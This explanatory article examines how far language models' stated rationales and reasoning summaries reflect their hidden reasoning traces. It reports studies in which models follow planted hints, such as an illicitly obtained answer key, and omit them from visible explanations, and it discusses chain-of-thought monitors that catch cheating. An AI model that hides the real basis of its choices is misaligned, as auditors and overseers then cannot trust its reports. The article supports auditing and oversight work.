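# What short stated rationales from language models can and cannot reveal about their hidden reasoning

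## Four texts that can be mistaken for a model's reasoning

A stated rationale is a short reason that a language model gives for a choice. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, now help people decide which applicant to interview or whether a post breaks a forum's rules. Anyone who wants to know why a model made a choice can ask it, and the model nearly always replies with a fluent sentence or two. Software can also request a rationale and store it with the choice for someone to read months later.

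A model's short stated rationale is often a different text from the reasoning that produced its choice, though a reader will probably take it for that reasoning. Many current models write out long reasoning before they answer, several of the companies that run them keep that reasoning hidden, and the rationale may come from a separate request that never had access to it. There are therefore two questions about a stated rationale, and their answers can differ: whether it reports the hidden reasoning, and whether it correctly describes what the choice depends on.

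### How a model writes, and what a reasoning model adds

A language model writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. To choose the next token, it passes the user's request and whatever it has already written through a fixed stack of layers of arithmetic. The layers produce a probability for every token in the model's vocabulary. The software draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that this takes billions of computations for every word. These numerical operations are the model's underlying computation. They developed during training rather than being written by programmers, and Anthropic says it does not understand how its models do most of what they do.

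A model has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many dependent steps it can compute for a single token. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) explains how written text gets around this limit. Information moves only from earlier layers to later ones, so a result computed in a late layer can reach the early layers only if the model writes it as a token and reads it on the next pass. A long enough chain of steps therefore has to pass through the text, which serves as a kind of memory for intermediate results.

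Researchers first got ordinary models to write such steps with prompts like "Let's think step by step". Developers train reasoning models to write at length before answering. A reasoning trace, also called a chain of thought, is the full text that such a model writes for its own use before its answer.

*DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes an unusually minimal version of this training. A template told the model to put its reasoning and its answer in separate pairs of tags. The model wrote sixteen attempts at each question, and a simple rule scored each attempt on whether the final answer was correct and the tags were in place, without scoring the content of the reasoning. Over the training run, the score of the model, R1-Zero, on a mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and its traces grew to hundreds or thousands of tokens.

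The training kept whatever text led to correct answers, whether or not that text accurately described the underlying computation. Training for the finished R1 model added a reward for traces that stayed in a single language, which made them easier to read but slightly reduced performance. It also included a safety reward that scored the trace together with the answer. A trace is working text, but developers may also have trained the model to make it look acceptable.

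### Who writes what, when, and from what

The following case is invented. A manager gives a reasoning model two applications for a warehouse supervisor's post, from Okafor and Lindqvist, and asks which of them to hire. The model writes a 900-word trace. Most of it concerns forklift licences and start dates. One paragraph takes up an eleven-month gap in Lindqvist's employment and sets it aside, and the last line settles on Okafor. The manager never sees any of this. The interface shows a 60-word summary in its place:

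> I'm comparing two applicants for the warehouse supervisor post. Both meet the basic requirements. Okafor's forklift licence is current, but Lindqvist's runs out in the spring, and a renewal could take weeks. I also looked at notice periods. Okafor can start in a fortnight, but Lindqvist can't start for two months. Since the manager needs cover soon, I'm going with Okafor.

The answer appears below the summary and reads, "I recommend Okafor, who holds a current forklift licence and can start in a fortnight." A week later, an auditor's script sends the model a new request with reasoning switched off. The request contains the two applications, the choice, and an instruction to give the main reason in one sentence. The model replies, "Okafor has more experience of leading a team."

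| Text | Who writes it | When | From what input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning trace | The model that makes the choice | Before the answer | The request |
| Reasoning summary | Usually another model | While the trace is under way, or after it | The trace |
| Explanation inside the answer | The model that makes the choice | After the trace, as part of the answer | The request, the trace and the answer so far |
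| Rationale from a separate non-reasoning call | The same model or a different one, with no trace first | After the choice, by seconds or by months | Only what the new request contains |

The order of writing decides which texts could have influenced the choice at all. *CRAFT* (2026), a paper on explaining the decisions of AI in mobile networks, puts the order into a formula. If $x$ is the request, $t$ the trace and $y$ the answer, then

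$$p(t, y \mid x) = p(t \mid x)\, p(y \mid x, t)$$

The model first draws a trace given the request, then an answer given both. The trace can therefore be a cause of the answer, though the formula doesn't guarantee that it is. The auditor's one-sentence rationale $r$ comes from $p(r \mid x, y)$, which doesn't include the trace. Provider settings determine whether any of the trace reaches a later call. Because the answer $y$ is already fixed, the rationale cannot have helped to produce it.

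The summary is the easiest text to mistake for the trace because it appears where the trace would be. Anthropic showed raw traces when it introduced extended thinking, but it no longer does. According to *Thinking*, Anthropic's current developer documentation, a different model writes the summary, the reasoning model never receives it, and no setting returns the raw text. OpenAI's *Reasoning models* describes a similar arrangement in which developers can request a summary, and Google's *Gemini thinking* also describes summarized versions of the model's "raw thoughts".

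The style of these summaries makes them easier to mistake for the reasoning itself. In OpenAI's sample for a question about the capital of France, the answer is six words long and the summary is more than seventy. The summary is written in the first person throughout and includes a thought about adding a hint of the city's charm. It reads like someone thinking, and a reader cannot tell how closely it follows the trace.

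Sometimes the summary of a model's reasoning is empty. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-5.4 the facts of 22 free-speech cases from the European Court of Human Rights and asked it to assess each case and forecast the ruling. Across three prompts, the model used an average of 1,709 to 3,550 tokens on hidden reasoning and 963 to 1,341 on the visible answer, yet the summary was empty in 50%, 20% or 7% of cases, depending on the prompt. An empty summary is therefore not evidence that the model did little reasoning. Raina and colleagues graded only the legal assessment in the answer, not the hidden reasoning, which is a sound way to grade an argument but doesn't show how the model reached its forecast.

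An explanation inside the answer has one advantage over a later rationale, because the model writes it with the trace still in its input. But it is also written for an audience. In R1's training, the helpfulness reward judged only the text after the trace, so any pressure to please a reader fell mainly on the answer. Korbak and colleagues similarly say that when a prompt gets an ordinary model to write out steps, those steps face the same pressure to look helpful and harmless as anything else it writes. Position also matters, since "I recommend Okafor" comes before the reason in the invented answer, and the model had therefore already written the recommendation when it wrote the reason.

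The rationale from a separate non-reasoning call has the weakest connection to the original event. A different model may even have written it. Anthropic lets developers switch reasoning off on some models but not on others, such as Claude Fable 5.2, so a non-reasoning rationale for a choice by Fable 5.2 has to come from another model. Even when the same model writes the rationale, Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Plausible to Actionable* that it has no privileged view of its earlier prediction. A model generates an explanation by the same process as any other text, and it gets no record of how it made the prediction. The auditor's call took two applications and a verdict as input and produced a sentence that fitted them.

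### Two gaps

The auditor's sentence may fail to reveal the cause of the choice for two reasons. The first is that the rationale may not match the trace. In the invented case, the rationale is "more experience of leading a team", but that isn't the argument in the 900-word trace. Anyone with access to the trace can check this by reading it, but outsiders rarely have access.

The second gap is between the trace and the underlying computation. Reading the trace cannot close this gap, because the trace is only a product of that computation. Korbak and colleagues call traces incomplete representations of a model's reasoning, and *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) reports that the final answer could sometimes be read from a network's internal activity before the trace began.

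When a model answers directly, there is no trace between its computation and its stated rationale, and the two can differ greatly. Anthropic researchers looked inside Claude 3.5 Haiku while it added 36 and 59 without writing out any steps. They found one pathway that estimated the sum and another that worked out the last digit, and the two combined to give 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the schoolbook method of carrying the one. That method would also give the right answer, but it isn't the one the network used. The researchers suggest that the model learned to explain sums from explanations written by people but had to find its own way of doing them.

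### Faithful and plausible

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes plausible explanations from faithful ones. An explanation is plausible to the extent that it convinces people, and faithful to the extent that it accurately reflects the reasoning process behind the model's output. The paper gives the example of a system with an added component that learns from human-written explanations and then produces one for each decision. The component gets good at writing what people find convincing, but nothing guarantees that its text is related to the decision. A separate non-reasoning call closely resembles this component.

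They most fear explanations that are plausible but unfaithful. In their example, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and believes the explanation shows how the model reasoned. An implausible explanation would at least have made the judge cautious.

Jacovi and Goldberg also reject two ways of measuring faithfulness. The first is to ask people whether an explanation seems right. Anyone who could tell whether it was faithful would already understand the model and not need the explanation, so these ratings measure plausibility. The second is to test whether explanations help people do a task. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when the model is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would do better with this system because the nicer-looking highlights accompany the correct answers,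 but every highlight would misrepresent what the model relied on.

Their definition doesn't specify whether a reasoning model's "reasoning process" is its trace or its underlying computation, and this ambiguity matters more now than it did in 2020. A cleaner definition is that an explanation is faithful if it correctly reports what the model's choice depended on, whatever the trace contains. Whether the explanation agrees with the trace is then a separate question that needs its own check.

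Another advantage of dependence is that an experimenter can test it by changing something in the input, which creates a counterfactual, and seeing whether the choice changes too. Herrewijnen and colleagues are sceptical of such tests because the same input can produce different outputs on different runs, and removing a comma can be enough to shift an answer. Repeated runs and harmless control edits partly address this objection. They won't give a clear yes or no, but Jacovi and Goldberg don't expect one. Because any explanation simplifies, they consider strict faithfulness unrealistic and prefer to ask how faithful an explanation is, for which model and on which inputs.

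Suppose the auditor reruns the hiring choice many times with edited applications. The model still picks Okafor when Lindqvist has an up-to-date licence and an early start date, but most of its picks switch to Lindqvist when the two have equal years of team leadership. The separate call's rationale, "more experience of leading a team", would then be a poor report of the trace, which was based on licences and start dates, but it would correctly identify the factor behind the choice. The summary and the explanation inside the answer both matched the trace, and both would be wrong about the reason for the choice. This is unsurprising if the separate call went to the same model, because the feature that swayed it the first time could sway it again when it read the same two applications.

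Or suppose the separate call had returned, "Okafor has a current licence and can start sooner." This matches the trace, the summary and the answer. The auditor then edits the licences and the dates, and the model still picks Okafor. But when the auditor restores the original applications and swaps their order in the request, the model picks Lindqvist, and a new trace gives good reasons for that choice. The choice depended on which application came first. The rationale had repeated the trace correctly, but comparing the two more closely would not have exposed the mistake, because both left out the order of the applications.

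## What a separate call can know about the reasoning before it

In the hiring case, the auditor's script sent the model two applications and a verdict, without the trace. Nobody outside the provider could have included the trace's text, because the provider never releases it. But the provider may release an encrypted copy, and on some models a developer can send that copy back for the model to read again. Whether a later call can report a trace therefore depends first on what the provider returns, what the developer sends back, and what the provider's servers then pass to the model. The rules for this have changed considerably since 2025, so older accounts of what a model can remember are often wrong about current models.

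### What developers receive

Anthropic's recent models return no reasoning text by default. The response contains a reasoning block with an empty text field, and the developer must request a summary of the reasoning to see one. This applies to Opus 4.7 and later Opus models, Sonnet 5 and 5.5, Haiku 5.5, and every Fable and Mythos model. Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and older models return the summary by default, and its first few lines are more detailed than the rest.

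Each block also carries a signature, a long string of characters that holds an encrypted copy of the full trace. The developer can't read it but can send it back with the next message, and Anthropic's server then decrypts it and restores the original reasoning to the model's input. The server ignores anything the developer types into the empty text field.

OpenAI's arrangement is close to this. Developers pay for the hidden reasoning tokens without seeing them, and get a summary only if they ask for one. If they don't want OpenAI to store the conversation, the response includes encrypted reasoning for them to send back.

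OpenAI has also released the weights of two models, called gpt-oss, so anyone who runs them can read the raw trace. But OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* (2025) tells developers not to show the trace to users, since it may contain harmful material or reveal the developer's private instructions. It recommends showing users a summary from another model instead.

Agents produce another kind of text that a reader could mistake for reasoning. An agent is a model that works through a task in steps, using tools such as a file editor or a search engine. Before calling a tool, several recent Claude models can write a progress update on what they have just found and what they will do next. Anthropic describes these updates as written for the person watching the agent rather than as reasoning. In its example, an agent repairing a login fault reports that it has confirmed the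 cause and is about to edit a particular file.

The developer receives a summary of the update, normally a sentence or two. If the developer has asked for summaries of everything, the update arrives in the same kind of block as a reasoning summary, with nothing to distinguish the two. Someone reading the log later could easily mistake the update, which was written for an audience, for part of the reasoning trace. A newer setting, still in beta, avoids this by leaving the reasoning blocks empty and returning text only for updates. A missing update means little, because the model can skip any of them and writes fewer in long chains of tool calls.

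### Which models keep their earlier traces

OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API* (May 2025) said that the system discarded reasoning after each turn, which consists of a user's message and everything the model does until it finishes replying. The exception was tool use, where the model needed its earlier reasoning in order to continue after a tool returned a result. If a user asked o3, OpenAI's leading reasoning model at the time, why it had given an answer, the model could see the answer but not the reasoning behind it. The gpt-oss models, released in August 2025, follow the same rule.

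The default has since reversed on many models. With OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models, the next turn's input includes the available reasoning from earlier turns unless the developer chooses otherwise, and GPT-6.1 Sol supports the same setting. OpenAI also lists persisted reasoning among the features of GPT-6 Astra. Each response includes the setting that applied.

Anthropic's Opus models from 4.5 onwards keep all earlier traces in context, as do Sonnet models from 4.6, Haiku 5.5, and the Fable and Mythos models. Older Opus and Sonnet models, and Haiku models up to 4.5, keep only the current turn's trace. If the developer sends earlier traces to one of these older models, the server removes them, and the model handles the conversation "as if the thinking blocks were never there".

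Whether a developer can switch reasoning off is a separate matter, and it affects who can write a non-reasoning rationale.

| Model | Earlier traces in a later turn | Can a developer switch reasoning off? |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2, Opus 5.5 | Kept | No |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Kept | Only the reasoning before the answer, and not at the two highest effort levels |
| Claude Opus 5, Haiku 5.5 | Kept | Yes, except at the two highest effort levels |
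| Claude Sonnet 4.5, Haiku 4.5 | Dropped | Yes |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | Kept if the setting allows it | No |
| GPT-5.5 | Dropped by default | Yes |

A trace can also disappear when the conversation moves to another model. Only Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 can read Fable 5.2's traces, and neither accepts a request with reasoning switched off, so no call with reasoning switched off can read those traces. The same is true of Opus 5.5's traces, which only Opus 5.5 and the 5.1 and 5.2 generations of Fable and Mythos can read. These models may still answer an easy question without reasoning, but the developer can't force them to.

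Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* adds two more conditions. On the newest models, a trace stays usable only if everything before it is unchanged, including the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), the list of tools and every earlier message. An auditor who wants the model to see its old trace therefore has to add the question to the end of the original conversation without editing what came before. Traces from Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 also work only in the account that produced them or one linked to it, so an outside auditor with an unlinked account can't use them.

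OpenAI has similar rules. It removes earlier reasoning when the conversation moves to another family of models, to a less capable model in the same family, or to another organisation. Starting with GPT-6.2, it also removes reasoning when someone has edited the text before it. OpenAI says it does this partly to prevent distillation, which means training one model on another's output.

Some of these losses are easy to miss because when a Claude model can't read a trace from another model or account, the request still succeeds and the model answers without the trace. The switch between models can also happen automatically. If a model refuses a request, a fallback may send it to a different model, and none of the permitted fallback models can read the first one's reasoning. Both companies list dropped reasoning in a response field called `input_transformations`. A stored rationale is much stronger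 evidence if that field was stored with it.

### Four ways to ask for the reason

In the example of the manager choosing between Okafor and Lindqvist, $X$ is the request with the two applications, $T$ is the trace, $Y$ is the visible answer and $R$ is the rationale.

The manager could ask for the choice and the reason together. The model then reads $X$, writes the trace $T$, and writes the recommendation $Y$ and the reason $R$ in one response. The whole trace is in its input as it writes each word of the reason, so $R$ comes from $p(r \mid x, t, y)$.

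Suppose instead that the manager asks "Why Okafor?" a minute later, in the same conversation, on a model that keeps its traces. The software sends back the request, the encrypted trace, the answer and the new question. The server decrypts the trace, and the model reads all of it before replying. Again $R$ comes from $p(r \mid x, t, y)$, with the question added to the input. A model such as Fable 5.2 will probably write a second trace before it replies. The manager then gets a rationale produced by new reasoning about the old reasoning, and the model could weigh the applications differently the second time.

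In the same conversation on Haiku 4.5, the software still sends everything back, but the server removes the old trace, so the model reads only the request, its earlier answer and the question. It will still reply with something like "I chose Okafor because", since the conversation shows that it recommended Okafor. The manager sees the same screen in both cases and can't tell from the reply's wording whether the model could read the trace.

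The auditor's script sends a new request with no earlier turns, so turning on OpenAI's option to keep all reasoning would have no effect. This fresh call contains much the same information as the follow-up on Haiku 4.5, but it presents the choice as pasted material rather than as the model's own earlier reply. Neither call contains the trace, and in both $R$ comes from $p(r \mid x, y)$.

### Why a call without the trace cannot track it

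The last two set-ups have a property that follows from the order of events alone. The later call, which draws a rationale given only the request and the answer, adds a third factor to the formula for the trace and the answer:

$$p(t, y, r \mid x) = p(t \mid x)\, p(y \mid x, t)\, p(r \mid x, y)$$

Now keep only the runs with a particular answer, which means dividing both sides by $p(y \mid x)$. By Bayes' rule, the first two factors on the right divided by $p(y \mid x)$ are equal to $p(t \mid x, y)$, so

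$$p(t, r \mid x, y) = p(t \mid x, y)\, p(r \mid x, y)$$

This means that $R$ is conditionally independent of $T$ given $X$ and $Y$. Across all the runs in which the model read these two applications and recommended Okafor, the traces will sometimes differ, but knowing what a particular trace contained doesn't help predict the rationale that a later call will give for the recommendation.

The argument needs two assumptions. The model's weights must stay fixed between the calls, since training the model on the trace in the meantime would give the second call some access to it. The random draws in the two calls must also be independent, so they can't share a random seed. $Y$ includes anything derived from the trace that goes into the second call, such as a reasoning summary, a progress update or a note in a chatbot's memory. If the auditor pastes in the 60-word summary about licences and start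 dates, the model can copy those details into its rationale.

Information theory gives a limit on how much can get through. Write $I(T; R \mid X)$ for the amount of information that the rationale carries about the trace once the request is known. Because the rationale depends on the trace only through the visible answer,

$$I(T; R \mid X) \le I(T; Y \mid X)$$

With two applicants and an answer that is only a name, the right-hand side is at most one bit, the information in a single yes or no. The auditor's call has no information about the trace except that it ended in "Okafor".

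Hangman tests this well because the host has to choose a secret word and stick to it, and a model can make that choice only in its trace. Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can't Play Hangman*, had four open-weight models play host for four turns. They copied each conversation into several branches. In one branch they asked for the word, and in the others they asked whether it was a particular candidate, using five candidates that fitted the letters so far. A model passed if it confirmed the word it had revealed and rejected the rest. The models passed in 2% to 12% of the conversations with the traces removed between turns, and in 82% to 98% with the traces kept.

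Baldelli and colleagues also prove that a more skilled model would still fail. If two secret words both fit the visible conversation, some guess requires a different reply for each. A host that reads only the visible conversation has the same probability of giving each reply whichever word is real, so it can't be right for both. A model asked about its hidden reasons without its reasoning trace is in the same position. Like the host, it still answers, but the questioner has no rules of the game to check the answer against.

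This independence holds only among runs with the same input and the same answer, and $R$ and $T$ can still agree. Across different hiring cases they will often match, because the same model reads the same applications both times and can reconstruct a likely reason. If the same consideration is nearly always decisive in a model's traces, the reconstruction will nearly always be right.

The argument also leaves open whether the rationale correctly describes what the choice depends on, as the auditor's sentence about team leadership could.

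### A hundred runs of the same choice

Suppose the auditor runs the hiring request many times on a model whose traces are readable, and keeps 100 runs that ended with the bare answer "Okafor". In 70 of the traces, the deciding factor is Okafor's experience. In the other 30, it is the name of Okafor's former employer, a well-known firm. For each run, the auditor then makes a fresh call with the applications and the choice, and asks for the main reason.

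Suppose the call always gives "experience" as the reason, and this matches the trace in 70 of 100 runs. The call is wrong about all 30 remaining runs, which depended on the employer's name, even though its overall agreement rate looks respectable.

Now suppose the call randomly returns "experience" 70% of the time and "former employer" 30% of the time. This is exactly the mix found in the traces, but agreement falls to 58%. The call and the trace match on experience in $0.7 \times 0.7 = 0.49$ of the runs and on the employer in $0.3 \times 0.3 = 0.09$.

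| What the call does | Agrees with the 70 experience traces | Agrees with the 30 employer traces | Total agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always says "experience" | 70 | 0 | 70% |
| Says "experience" at random 70% of the time | 49 | 9 | 58% |
| Reads the trace and reports it accurately | 70 | 30 | 100% |

These are expected counts, and a real sample would wobble around them. More generally, if a call without the trace says "experience" with probability $q$ and otherwise names the employer, its expected agreement is

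$$0.7q + 0.3(1 - q) = 0.3 + 0.4q$$

The highest value is 70%, at $q = 1$. However capable the model is, a call without the trace can't be expected to do better, and it reaches 70% by giving the most common reason every time. An auditor who picked the prompt whose answers agreed most often with the traces would therefore pick the one that hides all 30 employer cases. Those may well be the cases the auditor was looking for, since a preference for famous employers could be shutting out good applicants from smaller firms.

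So a high agreement rate is weak evidence that a call has reported anything about the trace. If experience had decided the outcome in 95 of the 100 traces, the constant answer would have agreed 95% of the time. A better check is to split the runs by what their traces contain and compare how often the call gives "experience" as the rationale in each group. The constant call gives it 100% of the time in both groups, and the random call 70% of the time in both. Only information about the trace can make the two rates differ by more than chance. Anyone can make this comparison on an open-weight model such as gpt-oss, but doing so on models with hidden traces requires the provider's cooperation.

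### When the trace is there to read

The accurate reporter in the last row of the table needs the trace, but the trace alone isn't enough. Baldelli and colleagues had their models play a second game, as a patient with a secret illness whom a medical student asked about symptoms. The four models passed in only 16%, 54%, 66% and 82% of conversations, even with every earlier trace still in context. Some of these failures may be of a different kind, since a model also failed if it revealed the illness during the conversation, and the one that scored 16% was prone to doing so. Still, the same models had done much better at Hangman with the same access to their traces.

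Providers may also prevent the model from repeating reasoning it can read. Anthropic warns that on Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5 and several other models, a request that tries to elicit the internal reasoning in the visible reply may end in a refusal categorized as "reasoning_extraction". Asking for the main reason in a sentence is a milder request than asking for the trace itself, but the closer a question comes to asking for the trace, the more likely it is to be refused.

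Even when a model replies, it may leave out the real content of the trace. Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) found this in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, when they planted reasons in the traces of three open-weight models and asked the models to explain the answers that followed.

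## Comparing summaries and visible explanations with full traces

Anyone can read an open-weight model's trace alongside its visible answer. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, compared the two for 12 such models, including DeepSeek-R1 and the larger gpt-oss model. The models answered multiple-choice questions with a misleading hint, such as a professor's opinion or an answer supposedly taken from the answer key without permission. In 10,506 of about 35,000 responses, the model chose the wrong option that the hint favoured. Young then searched the trace and the answer separately for words that would indicate a mention of the hint, such as "professor" or "unauthorized".

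| Where the words appeared | Responses | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Trace and answer | 3,402 | 32.4% |
| Trace only | 5,820 | 55.4% |
| Answer only | 48 | 0.5% |
| Neither | 1,236 | 11.8% |

Overall, in more than half of these responses, the trace contained words pointing to the hint but the answer did not. This share varied widely between models. It was 19.6% for Qwen3.5-27B and 23.7% for DeepSeek-R1, but 94.7% for Step-3.5-Flash. Results also varied by type of hint. When models followed the professor, 58.8% of responses mentioned the professor in both the trace and the answer, but when they followed the illicit answer key, 62.7% mentioned it only in the trace.

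In the models with the highest rates, the visible answer was usually just a letter, so 55.4% should not be read as the share of explanations that mislead. None of gpt-oss's 819 answers contained any of the words, but an answer of "C" omits the hint because it gives no rationale at all. Someone who stores rationales needs to know what happens when the answer does give reasons. Young offers examples of this from a close reading of about 60 responses, which is too few for a reliable rate.

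The most worrying example involves a question about diabetic patients with urinary catheters. DeepSeek-R1's trace contained a medical reason to choose option B. Its visible answer was D, on the grounds that diabetic patients pass more dilute urine, which leaves fewer minerals to build up on the catheter. This mechanism appears nowhere in the trace, but a reader would take it for the medical reasoning behind the choice.

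Step-3.5-Flash also chose D on this question, writing that it was correct "as indicated by the provided answer key" and, later, "according to the given information". Young calls the second phrase a euphemism because it avoids mentioning the unauthorized access to the key. That seems a little harsh, since the first phrase at least makes clear that the answer came from a key. The word search is harsher still, because for this kind of hint it looked only for "unauthorized", "stolen", "leaked" and "confidential", and so would count this answer as not mentioning the hint.

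The search can also produce false positives. Its terms for other hints included "source", "sequence" and "evaluation", which turn up in ordinary reasoning about science. A typical trace ran to more than 4,000 tokens, so it had far more chances to contain one of these words than a one-letter answer did. A difference in length this large would itself leave few answer-only cases, although Young takes their near absence as evidence that the gap is not a measurement artefact. Some omissions do look planned. One gpt-oss trace includes a decision to leave out of the final reasoning that the chosen option was false, "to avoid confusion".

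### When the answer gives reasons

A word search can't show whether an explanation gives the same reasons as the trace. In *Is Long-to-Short a Free Lunch?*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025) used another language model, GPT-4.1-mini, to compare the two. They tested eight small open-weight models from the DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 families, mostly on competition mathematics. They first collected cases where a model's answer changed when they added a hint or altered the setting, for example by telling the model that it was in development rather than in public use. The judge then read the question, the trace and the visible output, labelled the trace and output "consistent" or "inconsistent", and justified the label in a sentence or two.

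One check compared the final answer in the trace with the one in the output. For the smallest model of each family, the two differed in more than 30% of the collected cases. In those cases, the trace can't explain why the model chose the answer it gave.

Where the two answers agreed, the judge checked whether the explanation matched the steps in the trace. Yang and colleagues found mismatches in all eight models. In one example, the model's trace included a note that its result was not among the options and might be a miscalculation, but the output presented option A as correct "based on the provided information" and didn't mention the failed calculation.

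These results show that such mismatches happen, but they are a poor guide to how often. The rates cover only cases in which the answer had already proved unstable. The judge's instructions also described a model that guesses and then invents a justification, which may have encouraged the judge to find that behavior. There is some reason to distrust model judges in general. When Raina and colleagues had three stronger models grade legal analyses, the models agreed with each other more than with the law students who graded the same work. For thoroughness, each model's scores had a correlation of 0.16 to 0.33 with the students' average. Judging whether two texts match is probably easier than grading a legal argument, but a sample of human verdicts would still be useful.

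Yang and colleagues also asked the models to keep their responses within a token budget. The trace's share of Qwen3-8B's response fell from 78% to 33%, so the model shortened the trace much more than it shortened the text meant for the reader. A developer who limits reasoning to save money could therefore get an explanation twice as long as the trace it appears to summarize.

### What a summary can lose

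Commercial summaries are harder to check because outsiders rarely have the full trace. In the invented hiring case, the trace had 900 words and the summary had 60, which illustrates how much a summary might leave out.

In the trace, the model considered the eleven-month gap in Lindqvist's employment for a paragraph before setting it aside, but the summary doesn't mention the gap. An auditor checking whether the model holds career breaks against applicants would find nothing in the summary to follow up. Summaries can also leave out rejected options. If the model had seriously considered recommending neither applicant, a summary of why it chose Okafor could easily omit that.

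Summaries can also easily lose signs of doubt, because doubt often appears in a trace as repetition, which is probably the first thing a summarizer removes. A model may change its answer four times without ever writing "I'm unsure", and a summary that keeps only the final answer makes the choice look easy. In *When the Chain Breaks* (2026), a study of how people look for mistakes in traces, one participant searched for errors where the model repeated itself.

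A summary can also change the order of events. Suppose the model settled on Okafor in the second line of its trace and used the remaining 880 words to support that choice. A summary would probably still list the reasons first and the choice last, because well-organised paragraphs are usually written that way. The reader would then think that the model had compared the options before deciding.

For an audit, the most serious omission is a decisive cue that the trace mentions only briefly. Suppose the trace includes the sentence "The manager's note says Okafor is a family friend." A good summarizer would keep a sentence this short if it recognised it as important. But if the friendship comes up only once, without any statement that it settled the matter, nothing in the text marks it as important. The forklift licences, which fill several paragraphs, will look like the main reason.

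*Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026) provides some direct evidence that commercial summaries lose content. It reports that displayed summaries were much shorter than the traces they summarized and sometimes lacked their substance.

### Studies that had only summaries

In their study of European Court of Human Rights cases, Raina and colleagues graded only GPT-5.4's written legal assessments, not the summaries of its hidden reasoning. They considered a summary at most a "compressed, possibly unfaithful digest" of that reasoning and concluded that it contained nothing reliable to score. They compared the hidden reasoning itself to a student's notes during an exam, which an examiner wouldn't mark.

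Their token counts support the decision.

| What the prompt supplied | Hidden reasoning, mean tokens | Visible answer, mean tokens | Empty summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reasoning strategy | 1,709 | 1,341 | 50% |
| A legal expert's step-by-step strategy | 2,016 | 963 | 20% |
| A strategy the model drew from the court's own guide | 3,550 | 1,230 | 7% |

The empty summaries were most common under the prompt that produced the least hidden reasoning. This pattern may not hold generally, because there were only three prompts and the last one used a higher reasoning setting. If it does, a researcher who scored only the non-empty summaries would over-represent the cases the model reasoned about longest.

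Scoring the written assessment is also difficult. In *Tergek v Türkiye*, a case about printouts sent to a prisoner, the model wrote in one assessment that the facts strongly supported a finding that the state had acted unlawfully. Under the court's test, that alone would establish a violation. The model didn't draw that conclusion and moved on to the remaining steps, so a reader can't tell how that finding affected its forecast. Across 60 graded assessments, the thoroughness of the written reasoning was almost unrelated to whether the forecast matched the court's ruling (a correlation of 0.08).

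Summaries create a different problem for experiments that plant a hint and count how many traces mention it. On a model such as Claude Haiku 4.5, the experimenters receive a summary in place of the trace, so they are measuring the reasoning model and the summarizer together. Let $d$ be the share of traces that mention the hint, $k$ the share of those mentions that survive in the summary, and $f$ the share of the other traces for which the summarizer wrongly introduces a mention. The disclosure rate they measure is

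$$dk + (1 - d)f$$

Suppose 60% of a commercial model's full traces mention the hint, and the summarizer keeps half of these mentions and never invents one. The rate measured from the summaries is then 30%. An open-weight model that mentions the hint in 45% of its readable traces would seem to mention it more often than the commercial model, although it does so less often.

The bias will often lower the rate, as here, but a summarizer could also raise it by turning a vague allusion into a plain statement. The position of the mention may matter too, because on these Claude models the first few lines are more detailed than the rest. A hint mentioned at the start of the trace is more likely to survive than one mentioned halfway through. Young tested no commercial models, and notes that providers process traces differently, which makes direct comparison difficult.

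### Monitors with and without the trace

OpenAI can read its own models' traces, so it can measure how much a reader loses without them. In *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), the reader was a monitor, a second model that looks for signs of some property in the first model's behaviour. OpenAI used 13 evaluations across 24 environments. Some planted a cue and tested whether the monitor could detect that the cue had changed the first model's behaviour. Others tested whether the monitor could identify which of a few possible routes the model had taken to solve a mathematics problem, or detect cheating on coding tasks.

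The score, called g-mean², combines two rates. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of cases with the property that the monitor flags, and the true negative rate (TNR) is the share of cases without it that the monitor leaves alone. In its basic form the score is their product:

$$\text{g-mean}^2 = \text{TPR} \times \text{TNR}$$

A monitor that catches 90% of cheating and clears 80% of honest work scores 0.72 (0.9 × 0.8). A monitor that flags everything scores zero because it clears no honest work.

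Monitors that read the trace did far better than monitors that read only actions and final outputs, and the advantage held in almost every setting. When OpenAI let the monitor reason for longer about o4-mini, the extra reasoning helped more if the monitor could see the trace. OpenAI did not test monitors that read summaries. A summary might preserve most of the trace's advantage, or it might omit the lines that the monitor needed.

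In the original planted-cue tests, OpenAI ran each question 30 times with the cue and 30 times without it, and kept the question if the behaviour was more common with the cue. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, point out that many questions on which the cue had no effect would pass this test by luck. Their new method uses 60% of the runs to decide whether to keep a question and the other 40% to score it. OpenAI applied this method to a newer model in its *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), and monitors that could read the trace again did substantially better than monitors that saw only actions and outputs.

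Even a full trace doesn't settle what a choice depended on, as one set of errors in the GPT-5.4 results shows. In a test with planted memories, many traces explicitly referred to the planted material and appeared to use it. The monitor flagged them, but a separate grader found no bias in the answers, so the flags counted as false alarms. OpenAI suspects that the material affected the reasoning without changing the answers in a way the grader could detect, but it can't rule out that the model overstated how much it used the material. An accurate summary of such a trace would include a factor that may have made no difference to the choice.

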